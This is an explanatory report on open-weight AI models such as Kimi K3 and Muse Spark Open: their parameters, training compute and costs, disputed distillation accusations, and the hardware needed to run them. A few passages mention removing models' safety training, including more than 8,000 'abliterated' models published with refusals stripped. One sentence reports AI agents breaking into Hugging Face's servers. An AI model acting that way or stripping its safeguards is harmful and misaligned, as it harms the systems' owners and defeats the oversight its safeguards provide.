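# Open-weight releases and the compute barrier to frontier AI

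## Open weights, training compute and the frontier

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone may download them and run the model without the developer's help. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Meta in the United States have all released large models this way. Few organisations have the chips, money and skill to train such a model, but anyone with an internet connection and enough disk space can copy it after release. This matters for the common argument in AI safety that AI is easier to keep safe while high costs limit frontier development to a few organisations, because many more people can obtain a powerful model once its weights are published.

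### What the file contains

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which the model repeatedly makes mistakes and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) identify the weights as the most important component for governance, because they hold the result of the expensive training process and anyone who has them can change the model.

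A model's file size is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the space each one takes up. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes a family of six models. The largest has 379 billion parameters and a file of 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. Developers can make the file smaller by storing each parameter less precisely. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's information page for its largest model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about half a byte each. That model has more than seven times as many parameters as the largest K2-Horizon model, but its file is only about 1.4 terabytes, less than twice the size.

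Both models use a design called mixture of experts, which readers need to understand to interpret the parameter counts. An ordinary "dense" network uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts network divides most of its layers into many parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. In most layers of the largest K2-Horizon model, the router chooses eight experts out of 192, and one further expert processes every token.

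A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters, all the numbers in the file, determine how much memory it needs, because the next token may go to any of the experts. Its active parameters, those used for a single token, determine how much arithmetic each token takes. *K2-Horizon* compares a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 billion active parameters to a dense model with 32 billion, both trained on the same data. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark the team ran, though its file is slightly larger (75 gigabytes against 70).

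The table below adds Meta's Muse Spark Open, using figures from CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The K2-Horizon counts exclude the parameters that convert text into numbers and back.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 32B (dense) | 32.2 | 32.2 | 100% |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 36.2 | 4.7 | 13% |
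| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 376 | 23.6 | 6% |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 | 42 | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 4% |

### How a developer makes it

Training starts with pre-training, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous quantity of text. This stage uses most of the compute and gives the model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 15.1 trillion tokens at this stage. The team then continued next-token prediction on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material with much longer documents, a stage it calls mid-training.

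Training compute is the total arithmetic in all this, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A standard rule of thumb estimates it as

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The six comes from two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and roughly four more when the algorithm works backwards to find the corrections. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the rule gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. This rough figure excludes the later stages and any experiments the team ran beforehand.

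Post-training turns the general predictor into something people can use. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on relatively little data. The developer may give the model worked examples to imitate, or let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). The K2-Horizon team did both. It used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies of its largest model, for search, tool use and three other areas, then combined their weights into one model in a few minutes. A last round of training on examples followed, using some 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the pre-training total. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

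Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, normally belongs to this later phase and uses the same methods. It changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads them gets the refusals along with everything else the model has learned, and can change both with further training. Companies that run a model as a service usually add a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. This program isn't part of the weights, so someone running the model at home can leave it out. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because other people can modify an open-weight model and deploy it on their own.

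Inference is running the trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. By the same rule of thumb, it takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model took about as much arithmetic as generating 45 trillion tokens with it. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have to repeat that training and needs compute only for the tokens they generate.

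Users of open-weight models may need a lot of tokens. Newer models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. Moonshot AI obtained all its published scores for Kimi K3 at the model's highest reasoning setting, so someone who has the weights but can't afford to run the model at that setting should probably expect worse results.

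### Open-weight, open-source and closed

A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and other people can use it only through a service. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites Anthropic's Claude as a current example, since users cannot modify its weights. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone may download under Moonshot AI's own licence, but the company has withheld the complete training data and parts of the training process.

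People use the term "open source" loosely. CBS News calls Kimi both open-weight and open-source, taking "open source" to mean that source code is publicly available. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* says K3 is not fully open source because the data is missing. The stricter usage seems better because, as Özcan and colleagues note, outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code.

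K2-Horizon meets the strict standard about as fully as any recent model. Its makers published the final weights, 380 intermediate versions, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code for each stage. This material provides the knowledge needed to train the model, but anyone repeating the largest run would still need enough chips to perform about 10²⁴ operations.

### One release and two barriers

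On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 as a service and promised to release the full weights by 27 July. It released them as promised, and anyone with an account on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face could download them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledged that K3 trailed two closed models overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap varied by test. Moonshot AI reported scores of 93.5 for K3 and 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 23.4 and 32.3 on CritPt, a harder test of scientific reasoning.

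A "frontier-class" model is one close in measured capability to the best model of its day. The term needs a stated measure and date, since K3 qualified in July 2026 on the first test but much less clearly on the second. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of studies by a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at about four months for the first part of 2026.

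The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone outside Moonshot AI who downloads K3 has paid none of that. The *training barrier* is the money, chips, data and skill needed to make a frontier-class model. The *access barrier* is what a person needs to obtain, run and alter a model that someone else has made. Releasing weights does not change the training barrier for anyone who wants to make a new model. It does remove the need for the developer's permission, so the remaining access barrier is mostly hardware and know-how.

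Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between making a component of an AI system available and making it accessible. A published model that needs a great deal of computing power is available to everyone but accessible to relatively few, which excludes many academic researchers. They also examine other conditions, such as ease of use, which can widen access. A good interface opens a model to people with little technical skill, including people with bad intentions.

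### Five things to do with a published model

Someone may want to obtain K3, run it, modify it, serve it to many users, or build a successor to it. Each of these activities has its own cost, so a claim that a release puts a capability "in anyone's hands" can be true for some of them and false for others.

Obtaining the model is the easiest step. The 1.4-terabyte file takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and fits on an ordinary large disk. It is also the step that no one can undo, since anyone who has the file can copy it and pass it on.

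Running K3 requires enough fast memory to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters at once, plus the text being processed. Digital Trends expects that to take a powerful server with several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Smaller models need less hardware, and Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Users can also rent machines by the hour or pay a hosting company to run the model for them. Those who use a hosting company don't need to download the model, but they are subject to the host's rules instead of the developer's.

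Fine-tuning a model can take more memory than running it, because the computer must store corrections to the weights as well as the weights themselves. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model Meta released in 2024, which took 810 gigabytes to load at its original precision and 3.25 terabytes to fine-tune in full. Other methods use less memory by training only a small set of added numbers, at some loss of quality.

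Published opinion differs on how far this protects anyone. Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that individuals could change a model's behaviour "with minimal cost and effort". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, places the danger mainly with well-resourced actors, because the largest models are so demanding to serve and fine-tune. The models grew a good deal between the two publications, which may account for part of the disagreement. But Tse and colleagues also weaken their own reassurance by pointing out that one person who has stripped a model of its safeguards can publish the altered copy, and then nobody else has to do the work. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual name for a model edited so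 that it stops refusing.

The cost of serving a model rises in proportion to the number of people using it at once, and the service needs staff to maintain it. Licences can also restrict who may offer such a service. A company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it may sell access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Such terms probably constrain an established cloud provider more than an anonymous home user, whom a developer would struggle to identify.

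Someone with a model's published weights could build a successor in several ways. They could continue training from those weights. They could train another model on the original's outputs, a method called distillation, which researchers have used to fine-tune highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Or they could copy only the design and train their own weights, as the K2-Horizon team did when it took the layer counts and widths of three of its models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3. Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot by itself surpass the best models, and anyone trying to do that still faces the training barrier.

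### Who controls the capability

Few organisations can make such a model, but anyone can hold one if its weights are open. The developer of a closed model mostly controls what it can do, because the developer can decide who gets access, monitor how they use it, and withdraw a version that turns out badly. Anthropic used the first two of these powers when it banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The same powers can also obstruct legitimate work. After agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the safeguards on closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation.

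*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers release the weights, while others might concentrate a large amount of power if their developers withhold them.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all three powers over that model, but still decides whether to publish the next one. Whoever owns enough chips decides who can run the largest models at scale, and whoever can pay for a frontier training run decides whether there will be another release. If Moonshot AI keeps its next model closed, everyone who downloaded K3 will still have it, but they will have to wait for another developer to publish something better.

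## What it costs to train a frontier-class model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 with open weights in December 2024, and news outlets soon reported that it had cost about $6 million to make. In DeepSeek's own benchmark tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of the time. The $6 million figure was accurate for one part of the work, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to recalculate it.

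V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per active parameter per token, gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek put the cost of training its model at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour for 2.788 million GPU-hours. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The cluster processed each trillion tokens in 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000.

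An outsider can check this by working from the arithmetic to the money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour,

where utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves in practice. Epoch AI calculated that V3's pre-training reached about 23%, which is well inside the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for runs of this kind. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported, and thought the run if anything expensive for a model of that design. The rental price matters about as much as the engineering does. At the $1.50 to $3 per hour that Denain and Wu allow for, the same GPU-hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

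### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the official training run. It excludes staff, administration, earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component of a model to see how much it contributes. DeepSeek also reports that it never had to roll the final run back to an earlier state, so the figure leaves out no costly restarts of that run. Any attempts abandoned before the final run would fall under the excluded research.

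Post-training appears to cost only $10,000, for 5,000 GPU-hours, partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of another DeepSeek model, from the R1 series, whose training is not included in the cost table. The cost DeepSeek later published for R1 itself was also partial. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that this sum excludes the cost of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1.

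A rental price also depends on somebody else having bought the cluster. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. According to TechSpot, the firm estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation GPUs, with some $1.6 billion invested in servers. That sum covers more than V3, because DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, which also uses them for trading, and they will have been used for many other models and experiments. The $5.6 million figure is what a company would pay to train V3 if it already knew exactly how to build it and could rent 2,048 GPUs for two months.

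### Training compute at the frontier

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute for many other models and labels each entry with its confidence in the recorded values.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | likely |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | confident |
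| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | closed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative |

On these figures, GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 took roughly 120 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, and nearly eight times as much as GPT-5. The estimates for both closed models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, are speculative, so these ratios could be substantially wrong. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, GPT-5's training run would cost about $110 million and Grok 4's about $800 million.

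More compute did not reliably produce a better model. Epoch AI also scores each model on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and Grok 4 scored 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. However, Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later, so its developer had longer to learn from others. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 126. A developer in early 2026 could therefore beat the leading model from three years earlier with about a quarter of the compute.

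Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for several of the newest models, including Meta's Muse Spark, Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The formula can give a rough idea of the compute for Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters. Training it on the same 14.8 trillion tokens as V3 would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while keeping V3's ratio of 400 training tokens to each active parameter would have taken 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second assumption seems closer to common practice, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that the ratio of data to active parameters in open-weight models had more than tripled every year since 2022. At V3's cost per operation, the two runs would cost about $15 million and $42 million. These figures are illustrations, and K3's actual run may have fallen outside them.

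### Why the whole budget matters more than the final run

Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development (R&D) at about $5 billion in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. Two Chinese developers of open-weight models, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

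The MiniMax share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family. The shares are also based on spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation. Still, if DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, a $5.6 million run would imply between $25 million and $58 million of R&D compute.

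The training barrier for a newcomer depends partly on how much experimenting it has to do. A company that already knew what worked could skip most of the experiments and pay for little more than the final run. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't. They draw no firm conclusion because the data cover only three companies and the error bars are wide, but Z.ai's share suggests that following the leaders still takes a lot of experimenting.

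Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares total compute budgets and finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The underlying figures, which Epoch AI published separately, cover periods of different lengths.

| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Z.ai (January–June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
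| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

At a constant rate over a full year, the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax would together spend about $620 million on compute. Anthropic's $6.8 billion is 11 times that. For R&D compute alone, the ratio is closer to seven, because Anthropic spends so much on serving its customers. The gap is smaller still if the Chinese companies sped up their spending later in the year. Anthropic's numbers come from press reports of its own projections, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. However, Z.ai and MiniMax have separate budgets. On the same full-year scaling, Z.ai's R&D compute spending was about one eleventh of Anthropic's, and MiniMax's was about one twenty-second.

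### Innovating on less compute

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: making its own discoveries, copying theirs, and training on the outputs of their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than it helps the leaders. If both become twice as efficient, the gap remains tenfold.

DeepSeek's engineering is the best evidence for the first route. When a language model generates text, it stores numbers about every earlier token and uses them to produce each new one. V3 compresses these numbers into a much shorter list, which saves memory. DeepSeek also did part of the training in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that this change was worth somewhat less than doubling the available compute.

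The H800's slow connections were a harder problem. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model sit on different chips, which must constantly exchange data. Epoch AI estimated that sending tokens to their experts during the forward pass alone would have taken more than 11 days over the slower of the cluster's two networks. All the transfers together could easily have exceeded the 55 days that pre-training lasted. DeepSeek had the chips calculate while data was in transit and steered tokens towards groups of experts on neighbouring chips. V3 clearly outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model trained with about twice as much compute.

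Scarcity may encourage this sort of work. A developer loses less when a risky idea fails on a small training run, so a company planning a huge run has more reason to stay with methods it trusts. In Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, an analyst at the firm Silicon Data credits the model with "genuine algorithmic innovations".

Epoch AI nevertheless expects the richer companies to innovate at least as fast. Testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes compute, and some of the best ideas, such as the transformer design that modern language models share, save proportionally more on larger runs. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. And the biggest advances so far, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, though this argument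 is weakened by the possibility that they might have made the same discoveries with less compute. The stronger argument, it seems to me, is that richer rivals can also adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes.

### Copying what the leaders have found

A developer can learn a lot from a rival without access to its code. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and a successful product shows that the thing is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with limited public information. The team's system used about half the compute and scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, used roughly a tenth of the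 compute that Epoch AI guesses o1 used.

Epoch AI doubts that this can make up for a tenfold difference. A developer that understood a rival's method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which is evidence that they cannot simply copy what their rivals have learned. Ideas and researchers also move from followers to leaders, so the leaders benefit too. Reasoning models are probably the strongest example of gains from copying, but Epoch AI treats them as an exception because few single ideas save so much compute.

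### Distillation from closed models

The third route is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. In the strict sense, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A company that buys access to a closed model usually gets only the text.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family by fine-tuning them on 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored 49.1% compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several for the science test and of hundreds or more for the mathematics test, so a developer who wants one narrow skill can get it with far less compute.

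Broad ability is harder to transfer. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving. OpenAI's small models are another indication. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on tests of factual recall. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. A distilled model may look better on benchmarks than in general use, and its developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning across many kinds of task. The teacher model's owner can also restrict access to its best model.

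Taking the three routes together, Epoch AI thinks developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. But the lag of about four months in early 2026 suggests they can stay fairly close.

### The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax

How much the Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting capabilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It described resellers who spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account Anthropic banned.

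The three alleged campaigns differed greatly in size. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean MiniMax collected at least 100 billion tokens, some 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. At the $50 per million output tokens that Fortune (2026) reports for Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5, that much text would cost about $5 million, close to the price of V3's final training run. On the same assumption, DeepSeek collected only 1.5 billion tokens, much too few to explain how it trained a large model. They could still have been useful, because Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write out its reasoning step by step and grade answers for reinforcement learning.

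Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and other metadata, in some cases to individual researchers. Anthropic competes with the three companies and supports export controls on chips. It used the accusation to argue for those controls, saying that the Chinese developers' progress depended "in significant part" on American models and that distilling at scale required advanced chips. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reported that CNN had asked all three companies for comment, but included no reply from any of them. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee earlier that month.

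In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. According to Quartz (2026), he also accused the company of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot AI employee, who pointed out that Fable 5 had become public only two weeks before K3 and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Several outside experts objected that Kratsios had given no evidence.

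Xian's point rules out Fable 5 as a source for K3's pre-training. Fable 5 could still have been used for some late fine-tuning, since the K2-Horizon team needed only 13.3 days for all its post-training, and Xian's point doesn't apply to earlier Claude models. OpenAI's accusation has a similar timing problem. According to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026), OpenAI described a campaign of more than 10,000 attempts to extract its models' reasoning and linked a core of it to people connected with Moonshot AI. The campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, a week after K3 launched, so most of what it yielded could only have helped a later model.

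China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge against Moonshot AI and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). It repeated this in September, after several US agencies had issued a joint advisory. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures. The argument that distillation is widespread has some force, because American developers routinely distil their own models. But it doesn't settle whether the accused companies distilled a competitor's model against its terms of service, which is what the dispute is about.

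Given the detail of Anthropic's account, at least some of the three seem likely to have used distillation, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it improved any of their models. Other clues are weak. Users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, and testers found that Z.ai's GLM-5 did too, but Denain and Wu caution that a model could learn this from AI-written text on the web.

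### Who can still pay

Moonshot AI raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of over $20 billion. The $2 billion would cover V3's final run more than 350 times. Moonshot AI is very well funded for a young company, but OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly three times its 2025 budget. At that rate, OpenAI would spend $2 billion in about two weeks.

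The difference in hardware is just as large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of chips is equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, which have the same peak speed as the H800s DeepSeek used. In theory, that stock could supply the GPU-hours for V3's pre-training in less than two hours.

Epoch AI names five companies at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok). Meta's recent Muse Spark Open is among the largest open-weight releases, and OpenAI and Google have also published weights for smaller models. The other large releases come mostly from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which can afford training runs of several times 10²⁴ FLOP but have far less to spend on the work surrounding those runs. A well-equipped university can reach the lower end of that range, as it did with K2-Horizon, which used about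 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Most of these developers also depend on investors. MiniMax's expenses were about six times its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's were nearly twelve times its revenue in the first half of the year. Compute was the largest expense at both companies. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic also spent more on compute than on everything else combined.

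Epoch AI thinks the compute gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy and China's own production lags. Smuggled or rented chips could partly offset the shortage, and the longer term is harder to predict. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

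## What it costs to run a released model

Meta's Muse Spark Open and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are free to download, but the machines needed to run them cost tens of thousands of dollars. A commercial host will run K3 for a few dollars per million tokens, so an individual can use it for less than $50 a month. At the same prices, a company running a thousand copies around the clock would pay about $2 million a month.

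### How much memory a model needs

A rough rule for the amount of fast memory a model needs is

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter × 1.2.

A parameter takes one byte when stored at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The factor of 1.2 comes from Solaiman and colleagues, who estimate that inference needs about 20% more memory than the model itself. The extra is working memory, mostly for the numbers a model stores about earlier tokens.

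| Model | Weights at 8 bits | With working memory | Weights at 4 bits | With working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (816 billion) | 816 GB | 979 GB | 408 GB | 490 GB |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 2,800 GB | 3,360 GB | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB |

Moonshot AI published K3 at about 4 bits per parameter, so converting it to 8 bits would double the file size without adding information. The download is somewhat larger than the rule predicts, presumably because Moonshot AI kept some parameters at higher precision. Graham and Xu give its size as 1.56 terabytes in *Kimi's Tightrope*. Working memory brings the total to almost 1.9 terabytes. Compressing Muse Spark Open to 4 bits halves its memory needs, at the risk of somewhat worse answers.

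The 20% is only an average, because working memory grows with the length of the text. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B needs 123 GB of working memory for its longest permitted text, 128,000 tokens. That adds 15% to the size of the model at 16 bits and 30% at 8 bits, since compressing the weights doesn't shrink the working memory. Muse Spark Open and K3 both accept up to a million tokens. Llama's figure can't simply be scaled up to that length, because newer designs, like DeepSeek-V3's, store less per token. But a computer serving several people at once needs separate working memory for each.

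### Why speed depends on active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model keeps all its parameters in memory, but the computer reads only the active ones for each token, so the number of active parameters largely determines how fast the model runs.

Tom's Hardware's *Two Nvidia DGX Spark systems fused with M3 Ultra Mac Studio* divides inference into two phases. The model first processes the user's prompt, and the limit here is how fast the chip can do arithmetic. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and the limit becomes how fast the chip can fetch parameters from memory. The maximum speed for one user in this second phase is

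tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter).

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two linked Mac Studios, Apple's high-end desktop computers, each with 512 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. At 8 bits per parameter, the 42 billion active parameters used for each token take up 42 GB. One machine could read them 29 times a second, and two machines that each read half could read the full set 57 times a second. A dense model with 816 billion parameters would need as much memory, but the two machines would have to read all of its parameters for every token, so they could generate at most three tokens per second.

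K3's 104 billion active parameters occupy 52 GB at 4 bits. Reading them for each token therefore takes only about a quarter longer than reading Muse Spark Open's at 8 bits, although K3's file is nearly twice as large.

Actual speeds are lower, partly because linked machines must keep exchanging data. Apple (2026) claims that four Mac Studios run a model up to three times as fast as one. The German article *Apple und Meta machen gemeinsame Sache* cites an Apple technical report in which four Mac Studios generated more than 36 tokens per second, though the article doesn't name the model.

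A machine with too little memory runs a model much more slowly. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* reports that someone ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, at up to 17 tokens per second on an older 512 GB Mac Studio. The same person ran K3 on one machine at up to three tokens per second. At 4 bits, K3 takes up nearly three times 512 GB, so this must have required much heavier compression or keeping part of the model on disk. At three tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes more than five minutes, and a hard problem that needs 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes over four and a half hours.

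### Buying, renting and paying by the token

The cheapest 512 GB Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip costs $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). At that price, Meta's pair would cost about $44,600, and the four machines needed for K3 about $89,200. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) puts the price of four 256 GB machines, which can also run Muse Spark Open, at roughly $38,000.

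This hardware has become much more expensive. Apple sold a 512 GB Mac Studio for $9,499 in March 2025, before a worldwide memory shortage pushed up prices. InfoQ (2025) reported in November that developer Awni Hannun had run Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, on two Mac Studios of that generation. Two 512 GB machines cost about $19,000 at launch prices, less than half the price of the pair Meta used a year later.

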